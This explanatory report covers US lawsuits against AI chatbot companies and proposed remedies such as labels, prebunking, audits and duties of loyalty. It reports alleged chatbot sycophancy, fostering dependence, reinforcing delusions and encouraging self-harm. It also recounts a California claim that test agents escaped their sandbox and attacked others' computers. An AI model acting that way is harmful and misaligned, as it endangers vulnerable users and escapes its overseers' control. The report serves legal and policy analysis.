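Americans can sue AI companies under existing laws on consumer protection, defective products and negligence. These laws apply to most businesses, and none requires proof that a message broke the provider's content rules. Injured users, bereaved families and state attorneys general have brought cases under them. Two federal judges have refused to dismiss such cases, but no court seems to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot's flattery or emotional manner makes it defective.

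### What each claim requires

The details vary between states, but the usual requirements are as follows.

| Claim | What the person or state suing must prove |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | The company said or implied something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to them |
| Unfair practice | The practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh |
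| Defective design | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design created more risk than benefit, and this caused an injury |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care, took less than reasonable care and so caused harm |
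| Public nuisance | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with something the public shares, such as health or safety |

A company can often be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. The family of Adam Raine, the teenager California named Adam's Law after, argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

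Courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in defective design or negligence claims. A user who lost their savings investing in a friend's restaurant because a chatbot praised the plan would probably have to sue under consumer protection law instead, and show that the company had misled people about the chatbot's advice.

Deception law can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. OpenAI has promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. If its internal documents showed that it was optimising for time spent, a state could sue over the false promise without proving that the chatbot had injured a user.

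### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling came from a federal court in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and fallen in love with it. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

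Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to an analysis published by the think tank AEI, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reports, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots with other protected media, such as video games, but Conway wanted it to explain how they were similar. According to Courthouse News, she said it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

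The law professor Eric Goldman answers in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is speech, and that the real puzzle is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. Goldman is probably right that later courts will treat chatbot output as speech. But that wouldn't protect everything a chatbot writes, since companies can already be liable for speech such as defamation and false advertising.

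Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because courts don't usually apply product liability to ideas or words. She ruled that it was, but only for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The alleged defects included characters with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages and no way to report problems, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

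Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and that the First Amendment may prevent courts from ordering the supposed repairs. His second objection is stronger for features like "human mannerisms", which a jury can't judge without reading the chatbot's messages, than for a missing age check, which it can.

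Garcia's other claims mostly survived too. Conway found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough for the negligence claim to proceed. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed based on Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. The deception claim rested partly on characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist". Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

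She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of a defective product. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer liable for what other companies build with its models.

The parties settled before a jury or an appeals court could examine any of this. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and she might have reached a different conclusion after seeing the evidence. But the ruling gave other families a way to plead their cases.

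### How lawyers turn conversation into design

A company sued over its chatbot's words can raise a free-speech defence, so users' lawyers describe harmful conversations as the result of features the company chose to build.

Memory is one such feature. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) objected to "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In her lawsuit, she alleged that Character Technologies had used her son's personal data to hold his attention and so collect more data. Another is a human-like manner, which the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* calls Character.AI's most prominent design feature, noting that the company advertised "AI that feels alive".

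The cases against OpenAI centre on flattery. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports an allegation that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic". State attorneys general allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent.

Flattery is the hardest of these to separate from expression, because nobody can judge a compliment without reading it. A lawyer could avoid the problem by challenging the reward signal used in training, which looks much more like a design decision than any single compliment does. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings affected millions of conversations, and a jury could compare the model's behaviour before and after that change.

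### Suits over suicide and delusion

On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Some plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide. Others say GPT-4o caused delusions that led to psychiatric detention, debt or damaged careers.

One case concerns Zane Shamblin, a student who first used ChatGPT for homework. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that it encouraged him to withdraw from other people until he became dependent on it and severely depressed. They also allege that it romanticised suicide during a four-hour conversation before his death. Providers' rules generally prohibit encouraging suicide, but the months of growing dependence his parents describe are much closer to harm that breaks no rule.

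In February 2026 a California judge combined the state-court cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle issues common to all the cases, but it does not decide whether the claims are sound. Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October, and Tech Justice Law (2026) says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

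Other cases involve harm to somebody who wasn't using the chatbot. The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, both sued OpenAI after he killed her and himself, alleging that he did so because ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause one case because the other was already under way in a state court. He refused in April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his explanation that a chatbot might encourage delusions in a way that caused the mother's death but not the son's suicide, or the reverse. He didn't rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

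Courts can act faster when the danger is immediate. In the same month, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and fearing that he would use it to plan threats against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked for about three weeks, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. This remedy worked because the account to lock was already known.

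### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI falsely called ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable, and collected children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms range from suicide, violence and delusions to bad tax advice and weaker critical thinking. Florida filed a similar suit in June.

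By alleging deception, the states avoid some of the difficulties in the private cases. They can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew, and they don't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But deception claims are less useful against a company that makes no promises. A companion app that openly advertises endless devotion may harm its users without deceiving them.

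More states may follow. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on engagement, sycophancy and the treatment of children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In passages unredacted in October, the state alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots insulted one user about their weight, told them to starve, and encouraged another to self-harm (Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Replies like these would break most providers' content rules, so they suggest a failure of enforcement more than a gap in the rules.

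California's suit against OpenAI concerns alleged attacks by AI agents, not how chatbots treat users. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that experimental agents escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked other organisations' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) dates the suit to 16 November.

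California's suit will test whether unsafe AI development can be a public nuisance, though it doesn't concern how ChatGPT treats its users. If California wins, another state might make the same claim about manipulation. That claim would be harder to prove, because a break-in leaves clearer evidence than a change in what people believe.

### Is OpenAI the next Meta?

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The settlement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Five months earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*).

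The suits against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. In both, states accuse a company of misleading parents, collecting children's data and designing a product to keep people using it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the Garcia ruling as extending the reasoning courts had applied to social media.

Instagram's notifications and endless feed work the same way whatever its users post, so a court can order changes to them without judging anyone's words. A chatbot's product is its words, so if a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering, the company would have to change what ChatGPT writes, and a judge would have to decide how much praise is too much.

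The argument about addiction may also be weaker, because lawyers can't simply reuse evidence about hours of scrolling. OpenAI says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's media, replied that a chatbot can do a student's homework in seconds, so 15 minutes could matter a lot. She also doubts that OpenAI knows which users are teenagers.

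The Meta settlement mainly protects children, while many of the people allegedly harmed by ChatGPT were adults. Courts and legislatures are usually more willing to restrict what a company offers to children than what it offers to adults, such as a chatbot that flatters users who like it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots and children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that the agency should not hesitate to act if the facts showed that companies had broken the law. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

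The US Federal Trade Commission has not announced action on a January 2025 complaint against Replika, in which campaigners argued that the app's design deceives people into forming unhealthy attachments.

In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, and it plans to make executives testify (Curi (2026), in *Scoop*). The consumer protection investigation could lead to a lawsuit, but it centres on security incidents in which AI models hacked websites. The FTC also asked for marketing materials so it could look for misleading safety claims. Nothing reported so far suggests that it is investigating flattery or emotional dependence.

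### How companies defend themselves

Apart from free speech, companies may claim immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content provided by somebody else. This defence is awkward for chatbots because they write their own replies. A company could respond that the model works from users' prompts and other people's text, but ChatGPT telling a user that their relatives are spying on them is quite different from a search engine displaying a stranger's post. Whether Section 230 covers chatbots was still an open question in mid-2026, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, which suggests that a criminal investigation in Florida might produce an answer.

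Causation is probably a more effective defence. In Raine's case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Even if both statements are true, other replies could have made him worse, and a company can be liable for worsening an existing illness. A jury would have to read the conversations to decide whether ChatGPT made him worse.

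Someone who sues usually has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, the product must have more than doubled the risk, so the developer of a model that only slightly raises users' risk of making ruinous financial decisions would probably escape liability. Chat records can make an individual case much stronger, for example by showing that the chatbot repeatedly persuaded a user to set aside their doubts.

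Companies can also blame the user. Most usage policies make users responsible for what they do with a product, and in many states a jury can reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's own fault. But this defense is weak against a claim on behalf of someone like Suzanne Adams, because it was her son who had the disputed conversations.

A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI makes a related argument in response, that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

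Companies also point to improvements. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, though Common Sense Media says some of that version's protections don't work as intended. The states' allegations may all concern events before its release. Character.AI has restricted open-ended chats for minors, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky describes. New safeguards don't cancel liability for earlier injuries, but they give a judge less reason to order further changes.

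### Why lawsuits do little for public trust

The strongest private lawsuits have a named victim, a serious injury and a record of what the chatbot wrote. A lawsuit over lost public trust would have none of these. A woman who no longer believes genuine videos of her city council can't show which fake video changed her mind, and a court would probably not consider her doubt an injury.

A state could try suing for public nuisance, which doesn't require an individual victim. It would first have to persuade a court that the public has a legal right to trustworthy information, a large extension of a doctrine that usually protects things like clean water and safe roads. It would then have to show how much of the damage one company's product caused, though surveys can't yet isolate even the effect of AI as a whole.

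Consumer protection law could apply to some individual contributors. A state might sue a publisher that invents human authors for its AI-written travel guides, because buyers may have paid for expertise that didn't exist. The state may have no grounds to sue over guides that are dull but not deceptive.

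## What other remedies have been proposed, and what would they cost?

For harms that are hard to address through lawsuits, researchers and lawmakers have proposed labels on AI-made material, public education, outside oversight of AI companies and a legal duty for assistants to serve their users' interests. Each proposal addresses only some of the harms, and for most of them the arguments are stronger than the evidence.

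### How provenance data and watermarks work

Labels address undisclosed synthetic material. To apply them automatically, a platform needs provenance data, which is attached to a file and records its origin and editing history. The main standard for this data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

A camera or AI tool that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the file, then signs the record with a secret digital key. The signature also covers the picture, so changing the record or the picture makes the signature invalid, which anyone with the right software can detect. But a picture with a valid signature can still mislead. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it shows. For example, a signed photograph of a flood can appear above a caption that names the wrong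 town.

Signed data is also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or uploading the file to most platforms removes it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An invisible watermark lasts better because the tool hides it in the picture or sound itself, as tiny changes that a decoder can detect.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, recommend using signed records and watermarks together, so that if a platform strips the record, the watermark can lead back to it. Although Microsoft co-founded C2PA, the report acknowledges that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. Text watermarks are weaker still because paraphrasing can destroy them, so they would do little about mass-produced articles.

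Attackers can also use AI labels to discredit genuine material. For example, someone could use an AI tool to retouch one corner of a real protest photograph, and a platform might then label the whole picture as AI-made. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part changed.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones to offer it from 2028. The Act also requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, a standard that Young and colleagues consider unachievable.

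### How much do platforms label?

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried marks that free software could detect. In September 2026 the researchers uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) within a day. Instagram labelled 82% and X 41%. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read.

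Nobody had tried to hide anything in that test. The researchers also examined 400 public posts on subjects such as war, floods and politics, and identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a label. They could count only the fakes they recognised, and more convincing ones might be labelled at a different rate.

Suppose that 20% of clips are fake and platforms never label a genuine one by mistake. The chance that an unlabelled clip is genuine is then:

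0.8 / [0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − share of fakes labelled)]

| Share of fakes that platforms label | Chance that an unlabelled clip is genuine |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 33% | 86% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |

Viewers are therefore right to trust unlabelled clips more when platforms label many of the fakes, but they then also put more trust in the fakes that platforms miss. If platforms label 90% of the fakes, one unlabelled clip in 41 is fake, and viewers have little reason to suspect it.

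### What labels do to belief

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six images made or altered by AI. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 9 points on a 100-point scale and raised that of unlabelled images by about 2 points.

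That rise was probably smaller than the labels justified. Six of the nine unlabelled images were real, so an unlabelled image had a 67% chance of being real, up from 50% without labels. Participants didn't know these proportions, but the result hardly suggests that labels made them gullible. For unlabelled AI images alone, the rise was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

A more worrying effect of labeling AI images is that it can make people doubt true claims. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people judged true and false claims, some illustrated with AI images and some with ordinary photographs. Labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI images (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without labels). But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely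 to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. It also found that labels reduced belief in true posts, and that labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. The Debrief describes a smaller experiment on science posts with a worse result, in which labels made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible.

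Labels also do little against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points on average. Telling people that an expert AI model had written the argument made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. The arguments relied on evidence, and readers may have seen no reason to reject good evidence just because a machine presented it.

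Even a plain statement that a video is fake may not cancel its effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) warned people that a video was a deepfake, then showed them the video, in which an official admitted to a bribe. Of the 52 people who accepted that it was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty. In a control group that couldn't hear the confession, 12% thought the video showed his guilt. The official was fictional, so some participants may have been judging a character in a story.

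False labels also do harm. In a second experiment, flagging a real video of the confession as a deepfake reduced the share of people who found the official guilty on the basis of the video from 90% to 66%. Photographers and film-makers can likewise lose their audience's trust when their work is mislabelled as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a process for appealing such labels.

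A platform could discourage people from stripping provenance data by treating its absence as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that genuine material would then need provenance data to avoid suspicion, and a witness with an old phone couldn't supply it. Labels therefore seem worth having to show how a picture was made, as long as platforms don't present them as a guide to whether its caption is true.

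### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulative tactic before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the underlying theory in 1961 and compared it to vaccination, because people who see a weak example learn to resist stronger ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the best-known trial of prebunking, in which 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating ran as YouTube advertisements and reached about 5.4 million people. The researchers reported that viewers became about 5 percentage points better at recognising the tactics, at a cost of roughly five cents per view.

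Recognising a manipulation tactic doesn't always help people judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which prebunking helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, people who learned about emotional manipulation became better at spotting it, but they improved at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

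*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a July 2026 trial that compared lessons on misinformation strategies with a simple accuracy reminder and with no briefing. The trial found that the lessons improved people's judgement without making them more cynical. However, 15% of the people assigned to the lessons dropped out, mostly while reading them, compared with 8% in the other groups. Participants were being paid to read the lessons, so many more people would skip them at home.

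Most of this research concerns posts and videos, but the short notice about one-sided AI persuasion did protect people talking with a chatbot. However, a flattering chatbot may mix good advice with undeserved praise for months, and no trial seems to have tested whether an early warning still helps by then.

Generic warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only that deepfakes exist. On a scale from −3 to 3, belief in an official's guilt fell from 2.14 to 0.73 among those who watched a fake confession, and from 2.18 to 1.49 among those who watched a real one. The groups had only about 40 people each, but the researchers advise against generic warnings altogether.

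Education also has to cover the risks people tend to miss. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 American adults, found that people widely recognised invented facts as a risk but were often unaware of problems that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect data. Lessons in fact-checking won't help someone who doesn't know that user approval can train a chatbot to agree with them. Even good lessons leave the product unchanged and rely on users to resist manipulation.

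### Incident reports, audits and access to data

Most evidence of dependence and flattery is in companies' records, so several proposals would give outsiders more information. The simplest is incident reporting. Marchal and colleagues name three existing collections: the OECD's AI incidents monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. But collections that depend on news coverage will miss most psychological harm.

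A better model is Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which has collected reports of suspected drug side effects since 1964 and now accepts them from patients as well as doctors. A similar scheme for chatbots could let psychiatrists report when a patient's delusions worsen after long conversations with one. Researchers would no longer have to search old clinical notes for passing mentions of AI.

Such reports would show what to investigate, but not how common a harm is or what caused it. They would also miss people who don't know anything is wrong. Li and colleagues cite a concern that the public may lack the vocabulary and knowledge to report AI harms. A reporting scheme would also have to protect medical details and would need paid staff to read the reports.

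California will try a limited version from July 2027, when SB 243 will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret on its own, because a rise could mean that more users were in crisis or that the company got better at noticing them.

Independent auditors could examine a chatbot company's reward signals, sycophancy tests and A/B test results, which outsiders can't see. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

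The Act also gives researchers a right to some platform data. Rijsbosch and colleagues found this right of little use for their audit because the platforms' research tools leave out AI labels, so they had to collect posts with automated browsers. They recommend that platforms give auditors more detailed data and publish standard figures on labelling.

Conversations with chatbots are far more private than public posts, which makes them harder to share with researchers. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations used AI models to classify them, which suggests that companies could let independent researchers choose the questions and receive only the totals. The companies would pay for the analysis, and users would have to trust that nobody could identify them from the results.

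### A duty of loyalty

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must by law act in a client's interests. Clients depend on these professionals, tell them secrets and can't easily check their work. Balkin argued that online companies have a similar relationship with their users, because the companies know a great deal about users, reveal little about themselves and invite trust. He concluded that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. Under his proposal, companies could still sell advertising, but they couldn't win people's trust and then use their data against them.

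Balkin also had a constitutional reason for the comparison. A state can punish a lawyer for giving a client self-serving advice, even though advice is speech. If online companies are fiduciaries, he argued, similar rules for them should survive a free-speech challenge.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their duty would stop companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. They would add specific rules on recurring problems such as manipulative design, so companies would know more clearly what the law forbids.

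Both versions apply to AI assistants, which people tell more than they typed into search engines. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that developers should minimise conflicts of interest in AI systems and disclose any that remain. A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid an assistant from secretly promoting sponsored books when someone asks for a recommendation. It would probably also forbid training a companion chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving. It needn't cover a shop's own sales chatbot, since people don't expect a salesperson to be impartial.

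No country seems to have applied such a duty to chatbots, so the nearest evidence comes from finance. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American financial advisers who had a fiduciary duty with others who didn't, and found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted returns on clients' annuities by 0.25 percentage points. This is useful support, but a court can compare two annuities much more easily than two chatbot replies to someone whose marriage is in trouble.

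The best-known critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) by David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. They point out that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention, serving its users properly could mean giving up its business, and a duty weak enough to let it keep that business might change very little. They also worry that calling dominant companies trusted advisers would make them look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or banning harmful business models.

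Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a company would still profit from disloyalty that nobody could detect, and subtle flattery is hard to detect. The duty would therefore work best alongside audits.

A user's interests can also be hard to determine. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview may not want an assessment of their chances, and an assistant that always overrode such wishes would be unbearable to use. Loyalty to the user can also hurt other people. An assistant could help its user win an unfair argument with a partner or fill a website with five hundred dull travel guides. To address this, Balkin proposed in 2017 that companies using algorithms also owe the public a duty not to push the harms of their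 systems onto others, as polluters do. But that duty would raise the same problems as a public nuisance claim, including how to measure one company's share of the damage.

### Do rules on design avoid the free-speech problem?

Britain has tried to regulate lawful but harmful material directly. The Online Safety Bill of 2022 would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks to adults from types of legal content listed by ministers, and to state in their terms of service how they would treat that content. A platform could have chosen to leave all of it up. Critics said that companies would remove lawful posts to be safe, that "harmful" was too vague, and that future ministers could extend the list.

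The government dropped these duties in November 2022. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest platforms to apply their own terms consistently and to give adults tools for avoiding certain content, while keeping stronger protections for children. Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, objected that such material still harms people after they turn 18.

A ban on lawful but harmful chatbot replies would meet the same objections. Rules on design avoid some of them. A regulator can check whether a company keeps advertising out of its answers, or lets users turn off memory, without judging any conversations. To enforce a ban on chatbots begging users to stay, it would have to read some replies, but only to look for a narrow kind of plea. To enforce a limit on flattery, it would have to judge whether praise was deserved, for example by deciding how good a user's business plan was.

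A rule described as a design rule can still be blocked on First Amendment grounds. A California law on products that children use made companies assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking that requirement because it probably violated the First Amendment by making companies judge which speech was harmful.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to test for sycophancy and give a regulator the results, without limiting praise. Such a rule would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's testing before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Companies might challenge even this rule in court. In September 2024 the same court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A sycophancy rule would probably be more likely to survive,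 because companies would report how often a model agrees with false statements, which is a measurement rather than an opinion like a definition of hate speech.
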